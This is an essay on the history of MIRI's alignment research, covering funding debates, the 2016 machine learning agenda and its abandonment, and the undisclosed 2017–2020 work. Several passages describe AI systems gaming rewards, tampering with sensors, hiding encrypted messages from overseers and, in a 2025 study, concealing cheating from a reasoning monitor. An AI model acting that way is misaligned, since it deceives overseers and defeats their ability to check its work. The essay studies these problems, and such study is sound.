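Given the balance of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still "skeptical of the value of MIRI’s research". But it had become more convinced that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and a funder can support a long shot for that reason without expecting it to succeed. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make such a grant to a lab on the basis of one review. That caution was sensible, since a funder who consults enough experts will probably find an enthusiast eventually.

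Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI, in 2019, was $2,652,500 over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. In 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750. The four grants total about $14.6 million, but the later ones are weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of agent foundations, because they were for general support and MIRI was by then keeping most of its new results private.

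### Dewey's doubts and Soares's answer

Dewey set out his own view in an essay in 2017, a few months before the second grant. He called agent foundations by MIRI's other name for it, "highly reliable agent design", and began with the best case he could make for the research. The argument was that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system once it is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. So they should work out such an account first.

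He accepted much of this, including MIRI's complaints about AIXI and standard decision theory. But he doubted that the complete set of principles for ideal reasoning MIRI was looking for would apply to the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to fix or improve a real system. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes his remark that AIXI and Solomonoff induction "don’t seem to have been applicable to real AI systems". He also thought it counted against the work that so few AI researchers had taken it up, including some who cared about alignment and supported MIRI's ideas on corrigibility and human values.

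Dewey acknowledged that few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, though he thought it was a significant advance in philosophy. He blamed this on poor communication and MIRI's distance from academia, but he thought AI researchers' lack of interest was better evidence about the work itself.

Dewey gave agent foundations research about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it matured and little other alignment work took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent after accounting for other approaches. He favored training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could recognize that people would object to being killed without having a perfect model of human wishes, and it could ask when it was unsure. The comparison somewhat favored this newer approach because researchers had had less time to find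 its faults, and Dewey acknowledged that little work on it existed. Even at 10 percent, he wanted someone to continue agent foundations research because hardly anyone else would, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to do it.

Soares thought Dewey had summarized the case decently, but he corrected the part about catastrophic mistakes. He worried about choices that look minor early in a design but make the finished system very hard to align; he did not think every small flaw would be fatal. He compared such choices to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely outcome was that its system didn't work, or that the team could see it was misaligned and couldn't fix it in time.

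He also rejected the idea that each problem on the agenda should correspond to a particular disaster. MIRI expected the work to help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes" (quoted by Rice and Manheim). As a precedent, he cited probability theory, which researchers use to justify and analyze practical machine learning methods, and he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. That is a reasonable precedent for theory in general, but it doesn't address Dewey's narrower point that nobody had yet used results like MIRI's on a real system.

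### Four different arguments for the same work

The difficulty arose partly because people defended agent foundations for different reasons. Rice and Manheim distinguished four of these reasons and collected the objections to each, without trying to settle the debate.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about how AI can go wrong | It may speed up AI in general, leaving less time for alignment |
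| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agents, with or without an exact theory | Other research also reduces confusion, and a rough theory may be too remote from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe system from scratch | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any advanced system will behave | The same, and the goal is more ambitious |

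The last two differ in the way "there exists" differs from "for all" in logic. Specifying a safe system requires a theory that fits one design of the researchers' own choosing, but predicting any system requires a theory that also covers whatever other people build, including neural networks whose workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the prediction goal, though some critics seemed to assume MIRI wanted it.

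The goal of specifying a system is the closest to Soares's naturalized AIXI, and MIRI clearly did not reach it. Deconfusion is much harder to test. Demski wrote in 2018 that he did not believe there was a "true rationality" to discover, but that AI safety work seemed "fairly hopeless" while people were so confused about agency. Someone who holds this view can count a well-stated open problem as progress. Outsiders then have to judge whether MIRI's researchers have become less confused, and Open Philanthropy faced a similar problem in 2016.

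All these arguments except incidental utility also depend on the claim that other alignment research will probably fail without agent foundations. Dewey and Soares disagreed about that claim.

### The forecast about deep learning

The advisers agreed most firmly that agent foundations would be of little use if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called this a "strong consensus". It used "transformative AI" to mean systems that change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

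The 20 years end in 2036. As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and transformative AI by 2036 looks much more likely than it did when the advisers met. The condition in their forecast is therefore well on the way to being met. Two of the advisers had said in the public reviews that the papers might become relevant if AI turned out radically different from what deep learning seemed to be leading to, which has not happened.

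The advisers' conclusion also looks right so far. No leading developer is publicly known to rely on logical induction, reflective oracles or the theory of self-trust to make its systems safe. Training on human feedback, which is related to the approach Dewey preferred, has become a standard way to shape how language models behave. The 2019 paper on learned optimization helped people think about neural networks without providing an exact theory, so it supports the argument from deconfusion better than the argument from precise specification.

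In his reply to the reviews, Soares agreed with the advisers that, by default, people would probably not have a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems, and he had not bet on deep learning failing. He disagreed with them on two other points. He thought it would be easier than they expected for basic research to change which kind of AI came first, and harder than they expected to align a system that nobody understood in a principled way.

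The past ten years support the advisers' view on whether the course of AI could be changed, since MIRI's theory did not turn the field away from deep learning. It is still unclear how hard deep learning systems are to align. Human feedback works well enough for developers to sell their models, but that doesn't show that it will work on systems much smarter than the people giving the feedback. The advisers predicted only whether agent foundations would help, so they could be right even if no other approach turns out to be enough.

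## The 2016 machine learning agenda and why it was dropped

The advisers who doubted agent foundations thought it would be of little use if deep learning soon led to transformative AI. By the time Open Philanthropy published their views, MIRI had started a second research program for that case. In May 2016, MIRI announced that it would study how to make AGI safe if it could be built with methods like those of machine learning at the time. Half the research team planned to spend most of the next year on eight technical problems. The researchers solved none of the problems, and by June 2017 the program's leader had stopped working on it.

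### Why MIRI turned to machine learning

The agenda began around March 2016, when Taylor decided that safety researchers should think more about machine learning systems. At about the same time, some of her colleagues began to expect AGI sooner. Neural networks had recently learned to play Atari games and beaten a champion at Go, and MIRI took this as a sign that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general. After discussions with Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others, Taylor drew up a list of problems she considered worth studying.

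In a talk that MIRI later published, Taylor explained the agenda's three assumptions: future AI would look like a more powerful version of current machine learning, AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and building "task-directed" AGI was a good idea. She was not confident that all three were true, but she thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. A reply posted under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* calls this a "relatively pessimistic scenario", since there might be little time for alignment research and the technology might be no better understood than deep learning.

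A task-directed system does a fairly concrete job, such as building a million houses or curing cancer, and people help it by clarifying the goal and checking its plans. The more ambitious alternative is a system that learns human values and does whatever people would consider good after enough reflection. Taylor hoped that task-directed systems could prevent a global catastrophe, so that researchers could work on the ambitious kind under less time pressure.

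MIRI also had a practical motive. Most AI researchers would find these problems more familiar than logical uncertainty, so MIRI expected to find collaborators more easily.

In August 2016, MIRI said the program would develop "formal models and theoretical tools" to help align highly capable systems. Soares expected modest progress that year but found breakthroughs harder to predict. Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey were also going to work on the program, and Soares and Yudkowsky planned to split their time between this research and writing for a wider audience.

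### What would count as a solution

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted methods that would still work for systems far more capable than any that existed. They rejected any method that depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They had very strong guarantees in mind, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

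They gave the example of a program that learns to play a video game by maximizing its score. If the game has a glitch that gives out free points, a weak learner will probably miss it and play normally. A stronger learner is more likely to find the glitch and stop playing as its programmers intended. A safety method that works on today's systems might therefore fail because the systems improve.

In the same year, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which covers several of the same topics. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the finished agenda, "Concrete Problems" started with the long-term problems that were easiest to study in existing systems, while the agent foundations agenda started with the least understood ones. The machine learning agenda fell between the two. MIRI wanted to work on all of the agenda's eight problems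 at once, partly in case some of them had no practical solution.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

A program that learns from examples can easily learn the wrong pattern. Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known story in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. Researchers then noticed that the pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to measure brightness.

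The first problem on the agenda is to build a classifier that detects when its training examples don't determine how to classify a new case. If the tank pictures it was trained on include no American tank in sunshine, for example, it should refer such a picture to a person. It should also refer cases only when necessary. Ordinary neural networks don't do this, because they tend to be overconfident.

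In "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, an existing approach, the learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. If the remaining rules agree about a new picture, it gives their answer, and if they disagree, it asks for the correct one. If it starts with ten possible rules, one of which is always right, it asks at most nine questions, because each question eliminates at least one wrong rule. It never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and the right rule is always one of them.

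That is the kind of guarantee MIRI wanted, but efficient methods existed only for small or very simple sets of rules. The guarantee also requires one of the rules to be correct, which may not be true when the learner is much smaller than the world. Researchers had found a version that partly relaxes this requirement, but the number of queries it makes can grow exponentially with the number of features.

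Taylor tried a weaker assumption. Let Q(f) be the probability the system first gives to a rule *f*, and let P(f) be the probability it ought to give. She assumed that for every rule:

Q(f) ≥ P(f) ÷ k

If *k* is 100 and a rule should have a probability of 20 percent, the system must give it at least 0.2 percent. The system can start out badly wrong as long as it doesn't almost rule out the truth. In her talk, Taylor said early results suggested that such a system could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophic behavior, at least in some cases.

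### Robust human imitation

Programmers could have a machine do what a trusted person would do if given time to think, instead of writing down human values. The agenda reduces this to a simple case. A system has many questions with a particular person's answers, and it must answer new questions as that person would. A solution would include a scoring method that always gives better imitation a higher score, and a guarantee that the system's answers eventually become good.

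One candidate was the generative adversarial network, in which an imitator produces answers and a second network tries to distinguish them from a person's. The imitator learns only what the second network can check. If that network can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the imitator can pass with grammatical nonsense. Another candidate, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their behavior. It assumes that people pursue their goals well, which they often don't.

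Taylor and colleagues were also unsure whether a system could do very difficult work by imitating people. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, the system might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be harder to learn than engine design.

### Informed oversight

People can also train a system by rating what it does, but then they have to be able to judge its work. The agenda's example is a system that writes novels. It might copy an existing book and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Since plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect, even a person much smarter than the system could give the copied novel a high rating.

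In a more extreme example, a system draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in tiny details that would look random anyway. An overseer without the key, however intelligent, has no effective way to tell these pictures from ones without messages.

Christiano had suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action. A system that wrote novels, for example, might list the books it had borrowed from. The training would have to reward an informative report even when the report lowered the novel's rating. It was also unclear what a report should contain to reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought of.

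### Generalizable environmental goals

Programmers usually define a machine learning system's goals in terms of what the system senses. Suppose a robot's job is to put a sandwich in a room, and its reward depends on a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when they see food. The robot could earn this reward by holding a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, putting a rock on the scale and tricking the person. A solution to this problem would give the robot a goal that only a real sandwich satisfies, even though it learned the goal from the same camera, scale and button.

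Taylor and colleagues sketched one approach. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and this gives a known good state, G. The system summarizes every possible state S as a short list of numerical features, φ(S), and rates the state by how close its features are to those of G:

U(S) = −(distance between φ(S) and φ(G))

The system should choose features that help predict what it would observe after various actions. A real sandwich and a photograph of one look the same at first, but moving the camera reveals that the photograph is flat. The two states should therefore have different features, and the photograph should get a lower rating.

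This fails if the system can plug its sensors into a virtual world that always shows a sandwich, whatever the system does next. The predictions are the same as for a real sandwich. As a possible remedy, the agenda proposes allowing only features that change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it could still turn back and see an empty table, so the features at that point should be far from those of a real sandwich, say 10 units away. If the features can move by at most 1 unit per step, they are still at least 9 units away after it enters, and the virtual world gets a poor rating.

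Nobody had yet formalized or tested the remedy. It limits the size of each step, so a system that moved gradually into the virtual world might still get around it.

### Conservative concepts

Even a goal about the real world can have strange solutions. If programmers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and ask for another screwdriver, it might produce a tiny one, because tiny screwdrivers are cheap to make. The simplest rule that fits the examples probably allows tiny screwdrivers. The strictest rule allows only exact copies of the 10,000 screwdrivers, which the system can't make. MIRI wanted a rule between these extremes that would lead the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

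Searching for whatever a classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver doesn't work. In her talk, Taylor mentioned a network that correctly labeled a picture of a panda with 57 percent confidence. After researchers made a tiny change to the picture, the network labeled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. A system searching for high-confidence examples could find many such errors.

Conservative systems and systems that identify ambiguity respond differently when they are unsure. In MIRI's example, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and notices the cat. The ambiguity-identifying robot asks whether cats are food, while the conservative one assumes that they aren't. Taylor and colleagues did not know how to define "conservative" precisely, or whether the term referred to a single natural concept.

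### Impact measures

The sixth problem is to find a general penalty for unnecessary side effects. A system could successfully build a house for a homeless family but tear down the neighbors' houses for materials. Programmers could forbid that particular act, but they can't foresee every harmful side effect.

Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed predicting a few important features of the world twice, once assuming the system carries out its plan and once assuming it does nothing. The penalty grows with the difference between the two predictions.

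A new home is supposed to change the family's life, but their moving in counts as an impact, so the system might lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping them out. Taylor and colleagues suggested allowing effects that the finished house causes and penalizing the rest. This would permit the family to move in, but there would also be no penalty if the house later fell down because of a bad design. It would also penalize spending money on materials, even though the owner would accept that expense.

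### Mild optimization

An advanced system that has to make exactly 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it can find to make sure it hasn't miscounted. Intuitively, its programmers want it to try less hard. The obvious approach of letting it accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99.9 percent chance of success, may not work, because the first plan it considers could be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan may well qualify.

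Taylor had proposed an alternative called quantilization before the agenda existed. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Each action in that top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. So if costs are never negative:

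expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions. One causes a disaster, counted as 1 unit of harm, and the others cause no harm. An action drawn at random from this base distribution then has an expected harm of 0.001. In the worst case, the disastrous action also scores highest on the system's own goal, perhaps because it exploits a loophole.

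| Fraction *q* | Actions it chooses from | Expected cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 (picks the best action) | 1 | 1 |

A person using a quantilizer doesn't have to know which action is disastrous or why. Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best of the strategies that limit harm in this way.

However, a quantilizer is useful only if an ordinary action from its base distribution is safe and a random action from the top fraction has a good chance of doing the job. These requirements conflict when the job is very hard. If only one in a million of a person's possible plans would cure a disease, then at most one in 10,000 of the top 1 percent would. To succeed reliably, the quantilizer would need a *q* of about one in a million, which could multiply the expected harm by a million.

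Repeated use is also dangerous. If each decision has a 10 percent chance of disaster, ten independent decisions have a 65 percent chance of at least one. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and called the idea "not a magic bullet". It was still the most developed of the new ideas on the agenda, because it came with a proof and a definite limit on harm.

### Averting instrumental incentives

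The last problem is a broader version of the shutdown problem from 2014. MIRI looked for one method that would remove all of a system's incentives to protect itself, gather resources or deceive its operators, along with any similar incentives nobody had foreseen.

Taylor and colleagues started with a system whose operators can switch it from one goal to another. They wanted it to have no incentive to cause or prevent a switch, a reason to keep the switching mechanism working, and sensible beliefs about how its actions affect switching. They knew of no design that met all three conditions.

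They also considered a system that understands it may be flawed and shuts down because its operators are less flawed. The obvious way to build one is to have it list the ways it could be wrong and allow for each, but the list would come from the same flawed system.

### Why Taylor stopped

The *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed a new post about the agenda by Taylor, who was speaking for herself and not for MIRI. She wrote that progress had been slow, mainly because the problems were very difficult. Her work on ambiguity identification, done with Carey's help, now looked to her like a dead end, although she was not highly confident of this. She and others understood many of the remaining problems slightly better than before, but still too vaguely to make concrete progress.

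Taylor blamed how she had chosen the problems. They had seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition that she could solve them. Typically, she knew that an existing method had a flaw and noticed that people somehow do better. With logical uncertainty, by contrast, researchers could strongly suspect that some method would work given unlimited time, even before anyone discovered logical induction. Taylor admitted that such intuitions can be wrong, but thought they at least rest on a definite picture of the problem that research can test.

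She also found it unclear what a solution would look like. For environmental goals, she was not sure the problem had a recognizable mathematical statement. This made the agenda a bad match for her strong preference for theory over experiments. She had come to think that several of the problems were philosophically as well as mathematically difficult, so formalizing people's current ideas would fail because the ideas were confused.

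The agenda also covered most of the alignment problem at once. MIRI assumed that researchers would have powerful learning systems and looked for ways to make those systems do what people want. In agent foundations, by contrast, MIRI could make progress on how an agent should reason without first deciding what the agent should want.

Taylor was the official lead, but she mostly worked on other things. She worked on logical induction around September 2016, then on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about alignment, and later on strategy and how groups form beliefs. She thought this had probably been a better use of her time, but regretted that it made the official story "somewhat misleading". She still recommended the agenda to newcomers as a list of problems to think about.

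Her account is fairly convincing because it reflects badly on her own choices. MIRI's scores also support her view that the subject was hard, since its work on error tolerance had already fallen short of expectations in 2015, before the agenda existed. Her rule about strong intuitions is harder to assess because she compared a success with a failure after both had happened, and researchers may remember their early confidence better when it turned out to be justified.

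### MIRI's explanation

MIRI's explanation, that the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, is consistent with Taylor's account but omits that the program's leader had spent most of her time on something else. Donors who read only the official reviews would probably have assumed that MIRI had tried harder than it did.

MIRI dropped the agenda even though the case for it had become stronger. In April 2017, MIRI reported that its researchers now expected AGI sooner, and so thought it more likely to resemble current machine learning. But by then Taylor was working with Garrabrant and Eisenstat on flaws in Solomonoff induction, and MIRI was starting the research it would keep private.

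MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. It did not list Critch, the third researcher on the agenda, among the departures. The four new researchers were Marcello Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski, and the last three had contributed to agent foundations.

The departures also lowered MIRI's spending in 2017. In April it had planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million that year, most likely $2.25 million. By December it expected to spend only about $1.9 million, and *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) attributes the gap to higher turnover among researchers. The final total was just below $2.1 million, about $150,000 under MIRI's best guess. MIRI said the departure of the agenda's researchers was the largest single reason for the difference, so the work did not stop for lack of money.

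### Whether the agenda got a fair test

About 13 months passed between the announcement and Taylor's post. If three researchers had given the agenda most of their time, it would have received two or three person-years of work. It probably received much less, because Taylor was busy elsewhere and the team spent part of 2016 writing the agenda. MIRI gave up on the machine learning problems early compared with its work on logical uncertainty. Its researchers had been thinking about that subject since before the 2014 agenda, and Garrabrant had the central idea for logical induction only in February 2016.

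A short attempt can still be informative. Taylor complained that after thinking about some of the problems for a significant time, she could not imagine what a proof of a solution would assume or conclude. More months of the same work might not have helped.

But MIRI mostly tried theoretical work, although the agenda also proposed experiments. One was to build games with deliberate glitches and test which learners could score well without using them. Another was to combine existing methods for simplifying data and spotting unusual cases, then look for where they failed. Taylor's post mentions no such experiments, and in April 2017, as the agenda was winding down, MIRI was only starting to hire engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. The year was a reasonable test of whether a few theorists could quickly find a way into these problems, but it is weak evidence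 about whether anyone could make progress on them.

### What others have done since

Other researchers have made progress on several of the problems since 2017, mostly through experiments and with weaker guarantees than MIRI wanted. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training systems on human judgments. People compared pairs of short video clips, and one neural network learned to predict which clip they would prefer. A second network learned to act in ways that the first rated highly. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

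The same project also ran into the problem the agenda called environmental goals. People rated clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and they rewarded it when it looked successful. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

Developers later used similar methods on language models, which first learn to predict human writing and then learn from people's ratings. Imitation has proved useful for far more complicated work than MIRI could count on in 2016. But nobody has shown that a large language model will eventually stop making significant mistakes, which is the sort of guarantee MIRI wanted.

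Informed oversight has received a lot of attention under other names. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, described a system that guards a diamond in a vault and could tamper with the cameras. The center asked how to train the system to report truthfully whether the diamond is still there. It considered a series of proposals and found a way each could fail.

Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives overseers something like the report Christiano had suggested. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's reasoning on programming tasks, and this caught cheating much more often than monitoring the actions alone. The researchers then penalized the monitored model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. The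 reports can be useful, but the difficulty the agenda described, of rewarding good work without discouraging honest reports, remains.

Researchers have developed impact measures that work on small problems. In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals, even ones chosen at random. For instance, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer do anything that requires the vase. In simple grid worlds, and later in the more complicated game SafeLife, agents with this penalty did their tasks with fewer side effects. These tests don't show what a much more capable system would do if it could look for ways around the penalty.

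Researchers have also extended quantilization to sequences of decisions, which Taylor's version handled badly. If the hidden harms of different steps are independent, a computer can find the best quantilizing policy efficiently. In 2019, researchers applied quantilization to human demonstrations by ranking them with an imperfect score and imitating only those near the top.

One critic of quantilization argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that must describe its plan in fewer than log₂(1/*q*) bits. For *q* = 0.01 that is about 6.6 bits, which is enough to pick one option out of 100. If the argument is right, quantilization makes a system safer mainly by limiting how much it can do, and the system would have to give up much of that safety to solve a really hard problem.

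## The undisclosed research of 2017 to 2020

In the spring of 2017, as MIRI wound down its machine learning agenda, it was starting a larger program that it kept private. As far as MIRI has described it, the aim was to find a way to build capable AI that people could understand from the start. MIRI has explained the program's general themes, some of its tools and its reasons for secrecy, but has released hardly any of the technical work.

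### Shorter forecasts

In April 2017, MIRI gave several reasons for expecting AGI sooner than before. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would probably draw in more talent. Leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at AGI, and such groups showed clearer signs of making money. MIRI also cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program whose victory at Go had helped prompt the machine learning agenda. AlphaGo had overtaken the best professionals within a few months without any large conceptual advance, so existing methods might match people at other tasks more easily than MIRI had assumed.

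The change was moderate. MIRI's researchers disagreed, and by their combined estimate it was still fairly likely that nobody would build AGI by 2035. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, remembers a stronger shift in mood. At a conference in early 2017, she heard another attendee mention a "short timelines bug" that was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in five to 15 years, and she counted MIRI's leaders among those whose forecasts had shortened.

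In December, MIRI (2017) explained why it did not favor work on existing machine learning, even though shorter forecasts would seem to support that work by leaving less time for anything to replace current methods. It reasoned backward from a good outcome. Humanity would need time to decide what sort of future it wanted. To get that time, someone would first have to end the danger from careless AGI projects, most likely by using a limited AGI for a few science and engineering tasks. The builders of that AGI would have to be able to explain what every part was doing and why the parts were safe together. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to allow this without years of delay, so it wanted developers to pick an understandable approach before they built anything.

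That plan works only if an understandable approach exists. MIRI doubted that deep learning was one, so the forecasts of a shorter timeline made an alternative more urgent but left less time to find it. MIRI called the new work "very preliminary and exploratory", and in December it reminded donors that most of what people try in experiments doesn't work.

### The three themes

Nate Soares (2018) gave the fullest public description of the research in a November post he wrote with several colleagues. The work grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Soares listed three themes.

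The most ambitious line of research was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent is powerful partly because it is so general. The same procedure can train a network to label photographs, play Go or translate French, as long as a computer can measure the error. MIRI wanted foundations that would be broadly applicable for some of the same reasons but would produce systems that were much easier to align. It was not trying to match machine learning on speed or convenience, and Soares warned that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon. He acknowledged that there were many foolish ways to look for new foundations, but thought MIRI's ideas had a chance.

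He did not say what would replace the slope that gradient descent follows, or whether neural networks would still have a role. Charlie Steiner tried to imagine an answer in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a LessWrong post that linked to the original. He thought that any program able to recognize cats would be very complicated, whatever method produced it, but that designers might organize the complexity into reusable units, each about as large as a human thought, with few connections between them. Steiner was guessing from outside MIRI, but his doubt is serious, because if recognizing a cat takes millions of small distinctions, a new training method won't reduce that number.

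MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition". Engineers can read every number in a neural network, but they can't tell from those numbers what the network is reasoning about. Programs in the older tradition of "good old-fashioned AI" followed rules that people had written in terms of familiar concepts, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". Anyone could follow the reasoning, but nobody managed to write enough rules to cover the real world. MIRI wanted something as readable as those rules, without going back to them or entirely giving up the kind of processing that neural networks do.

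MIRI also wanted to run experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had yet simulated. Soares gave no example. In 2016, MIRI had been building a small simulated world containing a reasoner with access to its own source code. This may have been a forerunner, but MIRI has not said so.

In his pitch to job applicants, Soares said one question he hoped the work would help clarify was whether engineers can put a reliable limit, with no loopholes, on how much optimization happens inside a system. Such a limit would address the worry behind "Risks from Learned Optimization", that a search for a good design may find one that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal nobody chose. It might also help with mild optimization, the machine learning agenda's problem of getting a system to optimize less hard.

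The new research was close to agent foundations. Soares said that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory would probably not be excited by the new work either. He also reported that while working on the new directions, he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, in which an agent has to approve successors like itself. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually," but it was not among the major publications MIRI listed a year later.

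### What the tools suggest about the method

MIRI was more open about its methods. Its researchers built software to test their intuitions, and built further tools to run many such tests quickly. They wrote much of the code in the programming language Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory.

In Haskell, every function has a type, which describes what goes in and what comes out. Before the program runs, a type-checker rejects any code whose parts don't fit together. A function's type also normally shows whether it can do anything besides return an answer, such as write to a file or send a message. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) added that experience with dependent types was useful for its work. These are more precise, because they can refer to particular values. For example, a programmer can give a function that joins two lists this type:

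join: (list of n items, list of m items) → list of n + m items

The type-checker rejects the code if it drops an item. More elaborate types can express mathematical statements, and a program with such a type amounts to a proof of the statement.

The rest is inference. People choose tools like these when they want to know what a program can do before they run it. MIRI's researchers were probably trying to build systems from small, exactly described parts, so that they could work out how the whole would behave from how the parts behaved. That would fit the hope for transparent thinking, and it is nearly the opposite of training a large network and then trying to find out what it has learned.

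The choice of Haskell may also reflect taste, since Soares wrote that MIRI's programmers tended to be interested in type theory and formal logic anyway. The tools could not have solved the main difficulty. A type-checker can confirm that a network takes in a picture and returns a label, but it can't show why the network returns one label rather than another. Soares promised applicants clear feedback of the form "did my code type-check?" That is a good test of whether code does what its type requires, but not of whether the type is relevant to making AI safe.

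MIRI's best-known hire for this work was Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer who joined in November 2018. In his own project, he aimed to develop fast programming languages that allow strong guarantees about what programs will do. Soares considered this very ambitious. Kmett moved to Berkeley in 2019, and MIRI said he had given its engineering projects some practical grounding.

### What MIRI hoped for

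In his 2018 post, Soares wrote that when Fallenstein began the earliest version of the work about three years earlier, nobody knew whether her intuitions would prove fruitful. Since then, he wrote, one line of inquiry had kept leading to another, and "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of the staff hoped that it might "eventually open pathways to attacking the entire list of basic alignment issues". By this list he meant what people would need to align a task-directed AGI, the limited kind that was also the target of the machine learning agenda.

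The first statement describes what everyone at MIRI expected, and the second describes what some of them hoped might happen one day. Soares also called it "very possible" that, with the right hires, MIRI could clear up enough of its confusion in time to help the people who would build AGI. Two years later, in December 2020, he announced that the project had largely failed.

MIRI also hoped the new research would be easier to staff. It had only known how to speed up agent foundations by finding rare mathematicians who shared its research taste very closely. Now it believed that the work of excellent engineers from many backgrounds could be "efficiently converted into research progress". Soares said the new work seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so a new researcher needed less of that shared taste to see what to try next. This mattered for MIRI's plans because it is much easier to buy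 more engineering hours than to hire rare mathematicians.

### Deconfusion as the measure of success

The goal of the research was what MIRI called deconfusion, which Soares described as becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI did not plan to judge the research by whether it produced a working AI system.

His main example was infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so a child might subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 = 0. Soares said that his own thinking was this muddled at age ten, and that even the best mathematicians of 1700 did no better. Later mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, found a coherent way to compare infinite collections, and their concepts make the puzzle easy. Removing all of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves nothing, while removing only those from 9 upward leaves eight, even though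 both removals take away infinitely many numbers. So "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, and the child's subtraction is invalid. By age 20, Soares could think clearly about this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because he could learn Cantor's concepts.

Soares also described how Michael Faraday discovered much of what we know about electricity and magnetism by following an intuition he could express only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and reduced it to a few equations that other scientists could use. Soares thought MIRI's research was at best like Faraday's notebooks. He expected MIRI's ideas to become simpler over time too, though probably not as simple as Maxwell's equations.

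One thing about AI that confused Soares was what it means for a system to reason about the real world. A chess or Go program considers only positions on a board, which is one reason nobody worries that it will take over the world. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the world, even though the beliefs are wrong. Soares could not say exactly what the difference was, yet some of the dangers of AI seem to arise only in systems that, like the hunter-gatherer, reason about the world. He wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he thought that because of this confusion researchers could not yet do so for alignment.

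This explains why MIRI valued results that had no practical use. Soares was excited about logical induction because it was a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, and a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

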